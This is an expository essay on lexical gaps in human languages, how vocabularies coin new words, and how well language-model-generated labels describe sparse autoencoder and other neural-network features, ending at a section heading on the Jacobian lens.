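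The best-known systematic gap in meaning concerns "not all". English speakers can begin a sentence with "all", "some" or "no", as in "No birds are green". But Enguehard and Spector (2021) point out that English has no word "nall", so speakers need an extra negation to say "Not all birds are green". The linguist Laurence Horn reports in *Negation and scalar implicature* that no natural language has a single word for "not all" or "not both". The inference rule that excludes "an even number of" cannot explain the missing word for "not all", because "not all" obeys that rule. For example, if not all people in Amsterdam ride a bike, then not all of them ride a heavy bike.

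One explanation for the missing word is that "not all" is an unnatural concept for people. Another is that a word for it would rarely be useful. Most things are not red, so learning that some of the objects in a room are red rules out the common situation in which none are, while learning that not all of them are red rules out only the rare situation in which all are.

Zhou, Spector and Maldonado tested the first explanation in *An experimental assessment of the nall lexical gap* by teaching invented words to English-speaking adults. Participants learned one word for a shape completely filled with a colour and another for a shape with none of that colour. They then chose between the two words for a half-filled shape. Choosing the first word would extend its meaning to "some", and choosing the second would extend its meaning to "not all". If "not all" were unnatural, people should have avoided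 the second word. Instead, the 110 people in the analysis preferred it overall, with an estimated 95% probability that the preference was real.

Participants may have been relying on English, since most of those who learned the words as verbs took them to mean "is" and "is not", and English speakers may describe a half-red triangle as "not red". That would explain the preference for "not all", but it would also confirm that people find the idea easy. So even if no known language has a word for a concept, that is poor evidence that people cannot grasp it.

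### Can any thought be put into a sentence?

The philosopher Jerrold Katz went much further. His effability principle holds that every human language has at least one sentence for every proposition. A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, and Katz identified it with the meaning of a sentence. The principle doesn't limit how many words the sentence can use, so it allows for English speakers needing four words, "pleasure at another's misfortune", for what Germans call *Schadenfreude*. *Philosophy and Translatability* (Enos, 2022) examines the principle in detail.

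In a fairly brief argument for the principle, Katz wrote that speakers nearly always find a sentence for what they think, and that when they fail they blame themselves, not the language. He also expected human language to be well matched to human thought. Anyone who proposed a weaker principle would have to say where the limit lay, and Katz thought any limit would be arbitrary unless someone found a thought that one language could express and another could not.

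The linguist Edward Keenan answered that people often express their thoughts very imperfectly, citing all the papers he and his colleagues had started and never finished. Nobody has shown that the writer, rather than the language, is at fault in such cases. Keenan also saw no reason to assume that human languages are unlimited in what they can express when formal languages are not. The simplest systems of logic, for example, cannot capture arguments that depend on words such as "all" and "some".

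According to the blog post *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning*, nobody can prove effability, but a single counterexample would refute it, and every attempt to find one has failed. Enos is less sure. Linguists have reported that speakers of Nez Perce, a Native American language, have no way of expressing "must", but Enos finds such evidence hard to interpret, partly because a language has no clear boundaries. Enos concludes that the question as usually posed has no good answer.

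Even if Katz was right, the principle is limited in two ways. It covers only propositions, so there may be feelings and experiences that no sentence captures. It also concerns which sentences a language contains, not which ones its speakers can use. Katz accepted that some sentences are too long or complex for anyone to use, and he thought that creatures cleverer than us could use English to express propositions that no human could grasp. An accurate English description of a network's feature might therefore exist but be no help to us.

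### Describing a category without its name

In *Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication*, Rissman, Liu and Lupyan studied whether people can find a good description for a category their language has no common word for, and whether others will understand it. They used ten category words from English and ten from Chinese that have no common equivalent in the other language. Chinese *tiáowèipǐn* covers things used to season food, including pepper, sugar and soy sauce. The English word "ingredients" is too broad for this, and "seasonings" seems too narrow. In the other direction, Chinese has separate words for alcoholic and non-alcoholic drinks, but no everyday word for "beverages".

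The researchers recruited 157 Directors and 210 Matchers online. Each Director saw a grid of nine words in their own language, with three highlighted. For *tiáowèipǐn*, the highlighted words might be "pepper", "sugar" and "soy sauce". Two of the other words were similar enough to be picked by mistake, and four were unrelated. The Director wrote a clue that could not include any word in the grid. A Matcher who spoke the same language then saw the nine words in a different order, without the highlighting, and used the clue to try to identify the three highlighted words. The table gives the share of highlighted words that Matchers found.

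| | Categories with a Chinese word | Categories with an English word |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese speakers | 87% | 83% |
| English speakers | 82% | 88% |

Each group did better on categories its own language has a word for. Accuracy, calculated by subtracting the rate of wrong choices, was 74% without a shared word and about 79% with one. Lacking a shared word therefore made people less accurate, but they still succeeded most of the time.

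Having a suitable word helped only when Directors used it. When they wrote some other clue, their Matchers did no better than people whose language lacked the word. Directors used the available word less than half the time overall, but the rate ranged from 96% for *tiáowèipǐn* to 8% for the Chinese word for bodies of water. Words that Directors used more often tended to give a larger advantage, and only four of the ten Chinese words gave a strong one.

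Directors could write longer descriptions, but this did not remove the disadvantage, and longer clues were no more successful than short ones. The experiment provides little evidence about careful descriptions, however, because hardly anyone wrote one. English clues averaged 2.2 words and Chinese clues 3.5 characters. Some improvised clues worked perfectly, such as "salty foods without a bun" for French fries, onion rings and chicken wings in a grid that also contained "hamburger". When the Director's language had a word for the category, clues that joined or subtracted categories, such as "insects and rodents" for pests, were not measurably worse than the word itself. Across all twenty categories, though, English speakers' clues of this kind did worse than the intended words.

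A shared word helps because both people already roughly agree on what it covers. With an improvised phrase, the reader has to guess what the writer meant to include. Rissman and colleagues think that an experienced translator might compensate for a missing word, or that two people in conversation could quickly clear up a misunderstanding. Their Matchers could not ask questions, and neither can most readers of a feature label. A description also takes longer to write and read than a word. Even a small disadvantage can add up when people are in a hurry or when misunderstandings are hard to correct.

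The missing words did not seem to change how people thought. The researchers asked another 124 people to rate how similar pairs of items were, such as a mountain and a valley. Chinese has a word, *dìxíng*, that covers mountains, valleys and rivers, but Chinese speakers did not rate them as more alike than English speakers did. The study could still have missed a small difference. Rissman and colleagues also deliberately chose categories that were familiar in both countries, so their Directors only had to remind someone of an idea, which is easier than explaining a new one.

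## How do vocabularies grow when people need new words?

Speakers who lack a word can improvise a description, as English speakers did when they had no word for *tiáowèipǐn*. If they keep needing the description, they often settle on a name for what it describes. They can give an old word a new sense, join existing words into a compound, borrow from another language or invent a word.

### Four routes to a new word

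English speakers first used "face" for the front of the head. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T study uses algorithms to predict how word meanings change*, they then extended it to expressions ("funny face"), the surfaces of objects ("the face of a cube") and more remote uses such as "face danger".

Compounds often start as ordinary phrases. *Where New Words Are Born* (Ryskina, Rabinovich et al., 2020) notes that people used to write "soundtrack" as two words or with a hyphen. Its example of a borrowed word is "couscous", which writers also spelled *cuscusu*, *cooscoosoos* and *kesksoo* before they agreed on one spelling. Outright invention is rarer. Robert Heinlein made up "grok" for his 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, as a Martian word for understanding something completely. The word's form doesn't hint at its meaning, so readers have to learn it from how the characters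 use it.

How a language gets a new word depends partly on the subject. Ryskina and colleagues found that most new food words in their sample were borrowings, like "pesto" and "salsa", because the name arrived with the dish. Many technology words were compounds, like "database".

It is hard to say which route is most common. In Lehigh University's *The Evolution of Word Sense*, the psychologist Barbara Malt says that English speakers have more often extended an existing word to a new idea than created a new word. But Xu, Kemp and colleagues (2024), in *Word reuse and combination support efficient communication of emerging concepts*, analysed 2,828 English compounds from the past century and only 518 reused words. Their French sample had 409 compounds and 529 reused words. They did not choose these samples to compare how common the two routes are. As with lexical gaps, the count also depends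 on the definition of a word, since their compounds include "birthday card" and "urban renewal", which are set phrases on a stricter definition.

Xu and colleagues were more interested in why a speaker would choose one route over another. They imagine a speaker who already has a name for a new concept and a listener who has never heard it. The listener guesses the meaning from the existing senses of the word or its parts. A good name is short but makes the right guess likely, so its cost is

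cost = log₂(1 / p) + β × length

where p is the probability that the listener gives to the intended concept, length is the number of letters, and β sets how much brevity matters. Suppose that "card" alone gives a birthday card a probability of 1/16, and "birthday card" gives it 1/2. The short name costs 4 + 4β and the compound costs 1 + 12β, so the compound is better if β is below 0.375.

In English, French and Finnish, the names people adopted tended to be more efficient than near-synonyms ("strongbox" instead of "locker") or random alternatives. Literal names were more efficient than figurative ones such as "dish" for an antenna. But the researchers estimated the listener's guesses from dictionary definitions, which don't mention that a computer mouse looks like a mouse. This may make some figurative names seem less helpful than they are.

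Listeners need the full form of a name only while it is unfamiliar. This may be why people shorten names that become common, as they did when "biotechnology" became "biotech" and "chemotherapy" became "chemo".

### When one word for two things causes confusion

Reusing a word leaves people with less to memorise, but it can also cause misunderstandings. Thomas Brochhagen and three colleagues studied this tension in 1,995 languages from 193 families (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). They used wordlists, which give each language's words for a set list of concepts, to check whether a language expresses two concepts with the same word, words that share a part, or completely different words. For example, Spanish uses *lengua* for both "tongue" and "language", Mandarin *zuǐ* ("mouth") and *zuǐchún* ("lips") share a part, and English "table" and "chair" are completely different.

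Two words can also match by accident. To exclude most accidental matches, the team counted a pattern only if it recurred in at least a few language families. One of the researchers says in *Reuse what you can, differentiate what you must* that the exact threshold was a choice, but that the findings held when the team loosened or tightened it. The data contain 25,138 instances of a whole shared word and 193,587 of a shared part, according to *Why do both birds and planes have wings?*, a press release from UPF, Brochhagen's university in Barcelona.

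The researchers then compared these patterns with how similar the two meanings are and how often they come up in the same situations. Closely related meanings that are rarely both plausible in the same context, such as "breast" and "suck", are more likely to share a whole word. "Ankle" and "wrist" are also closely related, but someone who says "I've hurt my ankle" could just as well have hurt a wrist, and if one word meant both, the listener could not tell which. Pairs like this are more likely to share only part of a word, which keeps some of the benefit of reusing words and avoids most of the confusion. Unrelated meanings, such as "beard" and "two", usually have entirely different words.

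This evidence is about existing vocabularies, and the researchers did not observe anyone creating a word. The press release's conclusion that people tend to create new words where reuse would be ambiguous goes beyond that evidence, but an experiment with an artificial language makes it more plausible. In *Conceptual similarity and communicative need shape colexification*, Karjus, Blythe and colleagues (2021) found that people avoided using one word for two similar meanings when they often had to tell the two meanings apart.

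### Where new senses and new words appear

If people extend words to related ideas, the order in which a word gained its senses should be partly predictable. Ramiro, Malt and colleagues tested this in *Mental Algorithms in the Historical Emergence of Word Meanings* (2017) on 6,318 common English words, using a historical thesaurus that covers more than a thousand years and dates each sense. They treated two senses as similar if they share many levels of the thesaurus's hierarchy.

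Researchers gave five models the earliest sense of a word and an unordered set of its later senses, and each model had to predict which came next. The models were built on different assumptions about what the next sense would resemble: the word's original sense, its latest sense, its most typical sense, all of its senses on average, or whichever existing sense was closest. The researchers scored each model by the probability it gave to the true order. A word with four senses has six possible orders after the first sense, so random guessing gives the true order a probability of 1/6.

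All five models beat chance, and the closest-sense model did best. Ramiro and colleagues call this process chaining, because each new sense attaches to one existing sense. Over time, a word can gain senses far from its original one. "Game" meant entertainment in Old English. By 1250 it could also mean a plot, by 1290 a hunted animal, and by 1848 the meat of such an animal. No single idea covers all of these, so a reader who saw a feature labeled "game" would not know which part of the chain the feature tracks.

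The test is easier than real prediction, since the models were given in advance the senses each word would acquire. It doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen "mouse" as the name of a computer device. The best form of chaining is also unsettled. In *Infinite Mixture Chaining*, Yu and Xu (2025) report mixed evidence on whether people compare a new use with all of a word's earlier uses or with a kind of average. They propose a model in between that groups earlier uses into clusters.

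Ryskina and colleagues compared two explanations for entirely new words. Such words might appear where a language has a gap, or where people are talking more and more about a subject. The researchers collected American English texts from 1800 to 1989 and from 1990 to 2012, and selected 1,000 common nouns that were more than 20 times as frequent in the later period. A program turned each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts, so the researchers could find the older words closest to each new one. "Email" was close to "telegram" and "letter", and "renewables" was close to other words about energy.

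The researchers could match 720 of the new words with older words of similar length and frequency whose popularity had been stable. The neighbours of the new words had been growing in frequency much faster than those of the older words, and this difference was significant for every size of neighbourhood. The evidence that new words appear in gaps was weaker. New words had fewer neighbours on average, but once the researchers accounted for growth, the number of neighbours made a clear difference only in the largest neighbourhoods, where new words tended to appear in more crowded areas. The evidence for gaps was stronger in a comparison with control words whose popularity could vary.

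People seem to fill a gap in vocabulary mainly when they have more and more to say about the subject, which may be why English still lacks single words for so many kinship relations.

The method picks out words that became common, but not all of them were new. When the researchers looked up 100 of their words in the Oxford English Dictionary, they found definitions for 92, only 31 of which had gained their newest sense since 1950. The dictionary records "software" as an 18th-century word for textiles and dates its computing sense to 1958. A follow-up study, *From sunblock to softblock* (2026), found that both factors also matter on Twitter, though growing interest in a topic may matter less there.

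### A word that linguists made on purpose

Scientists often name things deliberately, as linguists did with the pattern that Brochhagen and colleagues studied. *Inference of partial colexifications from multilingual wordlists* credits Alexandre François with introducing the term "colexification" in 2008. A language colexifies two concepts if it uses the same word for both, such as one word for a father and a father's brother.

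Linguists already knew of many word forms with more than one meaning. *Lexibank, a public repository of standardized wordlists* gives Russian *ruka*, which means both "arm" and "hand", and German *Decke*, which means both "ceiling" and "blanket". Linguists also had older terms for such cases, "polysemy" and "homophony", but to choose between them they had to decide whether the meanings were related or two words merely sounded alike. Making that judgement is difficult for one language and impractical for a thousand.

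Colexification is simpler to test for, because it only requires checking whether the same form appears next to both concepts in a wordlist. A computer can do this, and two researchers who disagree about the history of *Decke* will still get the same answer. The test also made the term useful to people assembling large databases, who needed to describe what they were counting. One such database now covers 1,114 languages, and psychologists and computer scientists also study colexification.

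In *Coexpression and synexpression patterns across languages*, Haspelmath (2023) described the term "colexification" as "generally established" and built further terms on the same model. Others extended it to "partial colexification", for words that share only a part. The linguist Arnold Zwicky writes in *Terminology time* (2024), "First come the useful concepts, then come the terms for them." Although "colexification" was coined deliberately, it was made from existing parts, so a linguist who knows "lexical" and the prefix "co-" can guess roughly what it means.

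A single successful term cannot prove that instances, a test and a community are all necessary. The specialists' word "nibling", meaning a niece or nephew, has the first two, since everyone can think of instances and it is obvious whether someone qualifies. But the word has not spread, and most people can say "nieces and nephews" the few times they need to.

### Need and learning

Human vocabulary changes over time. *The natural selection of words* followed 4,000 groups of English synonyms from 1800 to 2000 and found that the most frequent word changed at least once in more than 42% of them. Words also change meaning, and *Semantic change in adults is not primarily a generational phenomenon* finds that this does not happen mainly through younger speakers replacing older ones. It traces words such as "monitor", which mostly meant a type of ship before it mostly meant "observe".

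A new word also has to be learnable. ICREA's *Word meanings in language evolution and language development show similar patterns* describes research on more than 1,400 languages, which found that words gain new meanings in some of the same ways that children extend the words they know. A child might call many kinds of vehicle a "bus". The researchers link both patterns to ease of learning, remembering and understanding. But a word that is easy to learn may still not catch on. Xu and colleagues note that speakers are more likely to pick up names they hear often, so an early, common name may stay in use even if a better one arrives later. A poor label for a neural network feature could persist for the same reason.

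People could coin a word for a network's feature even if English has none. They could use passages where the feature is active as shared examples, and measure its activation to check whether the word applies to a new passage. It is less certain that they could learn the category from those examples well enough to recognise new cases without consulting the network. They would also need a recurring reason to talk about the feature, and they are likely to have one for few of the millions of features in a large autoencoder. Researchers can train a language model to use a new token without a community of speakers, but people still have to learn what the token means.

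## How well do labels fit the features researchers find?

Whether a feature needs a new word depends on how well existing words describe it. Some researchers have tried to measure this by searching a network for parts that match a list of names. Others start with the network's features and have a language model label each one.

### Starting from a list of names

Network Dissection, from 2017, labels a unit in an image network with the category from a fixed list that best overlaps the regions where the unit's responses are in its top 0.5%. Bau and colleagues asked human raters to check these labels for a network that classifies photographs of places. The raters saw 15 pictures with a unit's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases were the method's labels, and others came from people who had described the units in their own words.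 The last two columns of the table cover only units that people could describe.

| Layer | Units people could describe | Human description accepted | Label from the list accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the last layer, 71% of the describable units got a fitting label, which is about 54% of all 256 units. In the first layer, 22% of all units did. The comparison somewhat favours free description, because a unit counted as describable only if other raters had already accepted the human phrase. Still, the gap between free description and labels is widest in the first layer, where units respond mostly to colours and textures. People could describe these units in English, but Bau and colleagues say that the list's colours and textures were enough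 for only a minority of them.

The method counts a unit as matching a label if their overlap score is above 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of units pass this threshold even in ResNet, the most interpretable network in the original study, and that only about a quarter of the listed categories match any unit. But *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learned 512 directions in a smaller ResNet instead of testing individual units, and 407 of those directions passed.

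The share of a network that the list can name therefore depends on how researchers divide the network. Bau and colleagues showed this by rotating one layer's activations at random. The number of different categories that matched at least one unit fell by 80%, even though the rotation loses no information and the network can be adjusted to work exactly as before.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) tested whether a network uses such units by removing them and measuring how accurately the network still classified each type of scene.

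Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, represent a concept as a direction in a network's activations, so no single unit has to match it. A researcher records the network's activations for pictures of striped things and for a set of random pictures. A simple classifier finds the direction that best separates the two sets, and the researcher labels it "striped". The researcher then checks how often a small nudge in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra" on pictures of zebras. The classifier will return a direction even for two sets of random pictures, so the researcher also has to compare the result with results for directions made from random sets.

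Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, build the names into the network. The designers choose a list of concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and train one part of the network to predict them from a photograph. A second part receives only these predictions and uses them to identify the species. If the network predicts the wrong wing colour, a user can correct it and see whether the predicted species changes.

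A named unit can predict its concept accurately and still carry information that its name does not cover, a problem called leakage. Suppose two species both have grey wings and no concept on the list tells them apart. During training, the first part of the network might learn to give "grey wings" a value of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for the other. A person would read both as "yes", but the second part can use the difference to identify the species. One test is to round every value to 0 or 1 and see whether accuracy falls, although rounding also removes real uncertainty about the wings. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that real models encode extra information this way, and that the obvious remedies don't fully prevent it.

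### Letting a language model write the label

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features from a single layer, far more than people can read through. Researchers therefore use language models to write and test the labels.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a typical procedure for testing feature descriptions. They took 200 random features from an autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini received up to 15 passages on which the feature was most active and wrote a short description, such as "math expressions". Using only that description, a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini then classified 100 passages by whether the feature was active. It was active on half of them, at various strengths, and inactive on the rest. The score is the share classified correctly,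 so random guessing scores about 0.5.

Most labels look good by this measure. Korznikov and colleagues report an average score of 0.90. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* applied a similar score to 2,061 features from a much larger autoencoder for the same model, and 1,347 of them (65%) scored at least 0.9.

Other tests give less favourable results. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, had a language model write rules for a random sample of features. The model produced a rule for 79% of them, but only 26% had a rule that passed a test on other tokens. To pass, a rule's accuracy on the tokens it should accept and its accuracy on those it should reject had to average at least 75%. The tokens came from a spelling task, which may have made it harder to describe features that track the subject of a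 longer passage.

In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability experts examined the features of an autoencoder for a larger Gemma model. Each expert judged a small number of features by hand, and a program extended those judgements to all 16,384. By these judgements, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained, and another 43% to 46% were active on passages in which the experts could find no pattern.

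These figures come from different models and standards, so they cannot be averaged into one estimate. The high scores come from tests of whether a label helps separate two groups of passages. A much smaller share of labels passes when people or stricter tests assess whether the label describes the feature.

### Why a good score can mislead

An autoencoder with random parts should score badly if a high score shows that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by keeping parts of the autoencoder at random values during training. In one version, they fixed the encoder, which determines how strongly each feature responds to a given activation, but let training adjust the threshold at which a feature became active. Roughly 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

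In another version, the encoder trained normally but the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction had to stay close to a random starting point. The average score was 0.88, almost as high as the 0.90 for ordinary training. The score could stay high because it depends only on when a feature is active, and the encoder that controls this was free to learn. The random encoder is the more relevant comparison. Most of its features did worse than a typical trained one, but its results still show that a label can predict a feature fairly well even when the feature was not trained. The language model's activations are already highly structured, so a random direction through them will probably pick out some texts that have something in common.

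Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found a similar problem with image models. They matched autoencoder features to attributes that people had annotated, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. Even an untrained autoencoder produces some matches, and a larger one produces better matches because it has more features that could match by chance. They therefore subtract the untrained autoencoder's score from the trained one's. Of the measures they compared, only this one reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

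Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive passages can also make a label look better than it is. Suppose a label is correct for 90% of the passages in each group, which gives it a score of 0.90. In ordinary text, the feature might be active on only 1% of passages. Out of 10,000 passages, the label would apply to 90 of the 100 active ones and 990 of the 9,900 inactive ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 passages that fit the label, or about 8%, would activate the feature.

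Zhang and colleagues found a real case of this among features for the first letters of words. One feature covered most tokens that begin with "b", but it was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". The written rule for this feature scored 0.93 on a held-out sample, but on the whole vocabulary it scored only 0.55 on a measure that combines precision and recall. They think such features track something close to "the letter near the start", which no simple description fitted well. Across 36 autoencoders and 26 letters, only 5% of the features they matched to a letter corresponded closely to it.

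They also checked whether a description leads back to the feature it came from. They started with 37 pairs of features whose overlap (the tokens on which both were active) had a good written description. For each description, they collected all the tokens that fitted it and looked for the smallest feature active on at least 70% of them. On average, only 19% of the tokens that activated this feature fitted the description. In 24 of the 37 cases, the search led to a third, much larger feature. A language model compared the meanings in 23 cases and judged 12 to be unrelated. For example, the search for a description of farming terms led to a feature for everyday German, French, Spanish and Portuguese nouns.

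The 70% requirement favours broad features, since the search would miss a feature that tracked half of the farming terms perfectly. There may also have been no single feature to find, because the descriptions were of overlaps. Even so, the result shows that searching for a feature by description can mislead, because a search for "farming" can return a feature that covers most of the farming terms but responds mostly to something else.

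A label can also accurately describe the passages that activate a feature even though the feature fails to activate on many similar ones. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tested for this by giving a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asking for ten new ones of the same kind. Of the 1,347 features with scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of their new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Poor imitation therefore does not explain most of the failures.

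The model wrote the new passages from examples and never saw the label. When the researchers also gave it automatic descriptions in early trials, the passages were less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general. The feature would therefore probably fail to activate more often on passages chosen only because they fit the label. Someone who relies on a feature labelled "harmful requests" needs it to activate on all such requests, but the usual score doesn't measure this.

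The score also doesn't measure how a feature affects the model's output. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and tested how well strengthening a feature steered the model's writing towards the labelled concept. The rank correlation between label scores and steering was about 0.30, which means that in roughly 65% of pairs, the autoencoder with better labels was also better at steering. When they used only the features that worked best for steering, the correlation was close to zero. They compared whole autoencoders, so this does not show that any particular well-labelled feature is useless for steering.

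### Why a bad score can mislead

A label may score low because the autoencoder drew the feature's boundaries badly, the model that wrote the label missed the pattern, or the test itself is faulty. A low score therefore doesn't by itself show that human language has no words for the feature.

Kim, Lee and colleagues built DECODE to separate some of these causes. Their experts blamed the autoencoder when a feature's examples had no pattern, or when two features divided a concept arbitrarily. They blamed the labelling model when they could see a pattern that its descriptions left out. After DECODE extended each expert's judgements, the autoencoder was blamed for problems with 44% to 47% of all features, and the labelling model for problems with only 5% to 9%.

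The autoencoder itself can make a feature hard to label. In one pair of features, the first was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". The second was active only on "state". Labeling the first feature "words beginning with 'sta'" would be wrong about "state", and no better English word would fix the problem.

The percentages are rough. As a check, one of the researchers spent about eight hours labelling 233 features with help from a language model. The experts' own judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65 for agreement with these labels, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the judgements the program had extended to other features scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The test features included many the program had flagged as difficult, which probably lowered its score. All three experts still found that most failures came from the autoencoder.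 A rule based only on automatic score thresholds missed many of these failures, classing 58% of the patternless features as well explained.

People can overlook a pattern too. One expert read a feature's label, "missing", before looking at its examples. Few seemed to match, so the expert rejected the label, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict.

Some models work on subjects far from everyday vocabulary. Boltz-1, for example, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, which are chains of building blocks called amino acids. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) first tested whether a feature's examples had anything in common, without asking for a description. They showed a language model four stretches of protein on which a feature was active and one on which it was not, and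 asked it to pick the odd one out. A feature passed if the model was right at least half the time; guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Only 17 of 141 features passed.

The Boltz-1 result depends heavily on the test, so it doesn't show that Boltz-1 mostly uses concepts foreign to biologists. Jedryszek and Crook tried the test on 20 features that each tracked one amino acid, where the right answer should have been obvious. The language model was right 17% of the time, worse than guessing, when it could write only 16 tokens, and 97% of the time when it could write 512. Had they kept the shorter limit, they might have blamed the features or the language of biology for errors that the limit caused.

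Even with the longer limit, the model seemed to use little information except which amino acid was highlighted. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids did slightly better overall, and passed 16 of the same 17 features. One feature that specialists could name narrowly failed the test, with a score of 0.42. Its description linked it to places where proteins bind zinc, which agreed with biologists' records. Jedryszek and Crook say that a failed description doesn't show that the feature is impossible to interpret.

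The descriptions of the 17 features that passed were fairly accurate. All of them named the right amino acid, which is unsurprising because the model that wrote them had access to it. Claims about the surrounding structure or function are harder to get right, and 11 of the 16 testable ones held up. One feature detected nine of the data's 23 instances of the HRD motif, a three-part sequence that has a name in biology but not in everyday English.

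Labels may sometimes fail because ordinary words can't describe the feature. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in two visual areas of the monkey brain, using a computer model of each neuron's responses. A language model described the pictures that excited or suppressed a neuron, and an image generator then made new pictures from the description. In V4, an intermediate area, the descriptions worked for nearly all neurons. In V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins, descriptions of what excites a neuron worked just as well, but descriptions of what suppresses it worked for only 56% of neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that some of these patterns may be too basic for words. Neuroscientists already describe V1 neurons' responses with mathematical functions, so a description may exist even where a short English phrase doesn't work.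 The language model also had only one attempt at each description, and more attempts might have produced better results.

### How many features have no name?

These findings don't show what share of a network's concepts lack a name, and methods that start from human names cannot measure it. Concept activation vectors and concept bottlenecks find only the concepts that researchers specify. Network Dissection leaves some units unlabeled, but these units could be meaningless mixtures, could need a phrase instead of a word, or could track something that nobody has named.

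Studies that start from features usually have to leave many of them out. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* began with a sample of 10,000 features and kept 2,061. The researchers excluded features that were too rare to provide 15 examples and features that stopped being active when the examples were shortened. Their test would not have worked otherwise, but they acknowledge that these exclusions may favour simpler features. They report that 65% of features scored at least 0.9, but this covers only the features that were easy to test. The share in the whole sample could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the excluded features would have scored that high, to 93%, if all of them would have.

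To save money, researchers can test only the features that reappear when they train the autoencoder again from a different random start. Jedryszek and Crook found that this filter made it much cheaper to find features that passed the test. But of the 17 features that passed, the filter would have discarded four of the five that responded to specific functional sites in proteins. Those are the features a biologist would most want to know about.

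Autoencoders can also miss concepts, especially rare ones. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four reconstructed the activations about equally well, accounting for 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The directions each one recovered were almost entirely the most common ones. Real networks may be easier or harder, but if the results are similar, many rare concepts never become features for anyone to label. Human languages also tend to lack words for things that people rarely discuss, so rare concepts may be among the most likely to have no name.

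Including every feature, as Kim, Lee and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem. Their experts classed a feature as noisy if they saw no pattern in its examples, but a feature that tracked a real pattern unfamiliar to people would look the same. Zhang and colleagues mention a unit in an image network that researchers had thought responded to two unrelated things, cats and cars. Nick Cammarata has since argued that it detects a shape they share, in which case it looked like a mixture only because no one had thought of the right description.

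The odd-one-out test can help find nameless concepts, because it checks whether people can see a pattern without requiring them to describe it. If people could reliably pick out the odd example for a feature, but every description they wrote failed on new examples, the feature would be a good candidate for a nameless concept. None of the Boltz-1 features was a clear candidate, because all 17 that passed the test also had a description that was at least partly right. But the judge was a language model that relied mainly on amino acids, which biologists have already named.

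## How much of a model's internal state survives being put into words?

Even a perfect label for every feature would leave out whatever the sparse autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Researchers can avoid that gap by translating a whole activation into words at once and measuring how much of it the words account for. Anthropic published two such methods in 2026. One turns an activation into a list of single tokens, which account for at most 10% of its variance. The other turns it into a few paragraphs of English, which account for 60% to 80%. Variance measures how far an activation's numbers spread around their averages, and it is a poor guide to how many concepts the words capture.

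### One direction for each token

The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ranks tokens by how much an activation generally raises the model's chance of writing them. To build it, Wes Gurnee and colleagues calculate an average for each layer of the model:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the layer's activation for the token at position t, and h_final(t′) is the final layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a derivative, which measures how much the final activation changes when h(t) changes very slightly. Each activation is a list of thousands of numbers, so the derivative is a table, called a Jacobian, with one entry for each pairing of a number in h(t) with a number in h_final(t′).

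The researchers calculate these tables for many positions in a thousand texts and average them entry by entry. Suppose raising the first number of an activation by 0.01 raises the first number of the final activation by 0.03 in one text and lowers it by 0.01 in another. The two entries are 3 and −1, which average to 1. Averaging weakens effects that depend on one text and keeps those that hold in general.

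To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J, which estimates the activation's effect on the final layer. They then apply the model's ordinary output step, which gives every token a score. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats J as the best local linear approximation of the layers it skips. Because J is only an approximation, researchers still have to change an activation and watch the output to learn what a token's direction does in a given text.

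For example, when one model processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list of tokens at its middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Exchanging the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so sums of token directions might rebuild any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations built from only a few token directions, usually 25 or fewer, each with a strength of zero or more. They chose 25 because, in a typical case, adding token directions beyond that helps less than adding random directions. The nearest point in the J-space is the part of an activation that tokens can express, and the rest lies outside the J-space.

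### A small part with a large effect

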